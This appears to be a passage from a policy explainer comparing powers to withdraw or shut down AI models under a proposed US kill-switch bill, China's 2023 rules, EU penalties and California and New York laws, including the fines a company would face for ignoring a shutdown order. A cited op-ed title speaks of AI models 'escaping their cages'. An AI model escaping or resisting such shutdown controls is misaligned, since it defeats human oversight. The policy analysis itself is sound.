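Critics also worry that foreign customers may avoid American models if Washington can switch them off. The State Department evidently shares the concern. Politico cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, the day before Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with those words in its title. But foreign customers had already lost Fable 5 under an existing law with no published standard for AI models. A statute with clear conditions for ordering a withdrawal might worry them less, provided officials stopped using the existing law.

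The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. It is still only a proposal. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce it.

### China's rules on public AI services

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there.

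Officials exercise most of their control before a launch. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China. After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it and correct the model. The measures define illegal content broadly, to include content that undermines state power or national unity as well as content such as pornography.

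If a provider breaks the rules, officials can punish it under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. They can also inspect a service and make the provider explain its training data and algorithms. They can have Chinese networks block a service based abroad.

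China can therefore order a model withdrawn from public use, with much less legal argument than Lutnick needed. The power covers only the service, so the developer can keep the model for research. Chinese officials are not known to have used it to withdraw a frontier model that people were already using. They seldom need a formal order, because companies that must satisfy them before launch have strong reasons not to surprise them afterwards, and officials can settle a matter with a phone call.

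### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on AI oversight, according to the opinion article *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). The California and New York laws on frontier models are about disclosure, and neither lets an official order a withdrawal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models fully and letting the attorney general ask a court to stop dangerous conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

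The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A state official who wanted to take a model offline would have to persuade a judge that the developer had broken some other law, such as one against deceiving consumers. This process would take far longer than an afternoon, and the state would have to present its evidence first.

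### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government be able to block unsafe deployments. A block would come before release, so it would not be a withdrawal, but it could stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

Critics had already raised the main objections to a blocking power in other disputes. David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to capture its regulators, and smaller developers could reasonably worry that a company with Anthropic's resources would win official approval more easily than they would. Yet such a power would also fall heavily on Anthropic, whose models are often the first to worry officials. Adam Conner's worry about favouritism seems more serious. Published standards and quick access to a court would reduce that danger. Without them, a blocking power would write the informal licensing of June 2026 into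 law.

### Eighteen days of refusal

If a company kept its model online for 18 days after a valid shutdown order, as long as Lutnick's order lasted (12 to 30 June), it could owe at most $360 million under the American bill, or $20 million a day.

For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU ceiling of 3% is €600 million. Article 101 sets no daily rate, so the ceiling is the same for one day's refusal as for 18. Ignoring exchange rates, the American maximum would reach the same figure on the thirtieth day.

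For a much smaller company, with a turnover of €500 million, the EU maximum is €15 million. But a company that only just met the American bill's revenue threshold would face the full $360 million, or 72% of the $500 million a year it earned from the technology. For Alphabet, the EU maximum of more than €9 billion would equal about 450 days of American penalties.

The maximum daily penalty might not deter a very successful company. A company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from a model would take in over $20 million a day, which would be enough to cover the penalty, though its profit might not be. If the company paid the penalty instead of complying, Homeland Security would need a court order to stop it.

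Neither authority could collect the money within those 18 days. The Commission has to give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and Homeland Security would have to offer a hearing. Under the American bill, a company also would not be penalized for a violation that results from a technical defect if it fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed for all 18 days because of such a defect might therefore owe nothing, even though its model had kept running just as long.

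### The laws compared

| Element | EU AI Act | US AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | China's 2023 measures | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the model itself | Yes | Yes, for costly systems run by large companies | Over public services only | No |
| Stated trigger | "Necessary and appropriate"; for urgent measures, an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage | An incident that has already occurred; mostly excludes misuse | A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one | None for withdrawal |
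| Way to establish the facts | Evaluation, with access to the weights | Incident reports, subpoenas and investigations | Inspections and compulsory explanations | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Clear command | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Suspend the service | None |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $20 million a day | Mostly under other Chinese laws | Fines for breaking disclosure rules |
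| Reach over cloud hosts | Only through the model's provider | Yes, if the host earns enough from the system | Yes, if the host offers the service to the public | No |
| Prompt review | EU courts, with no automatic suspension | Reconsideration within five days, then an appeals court with no deadline | Ordinary administrative appeals | No order to review |
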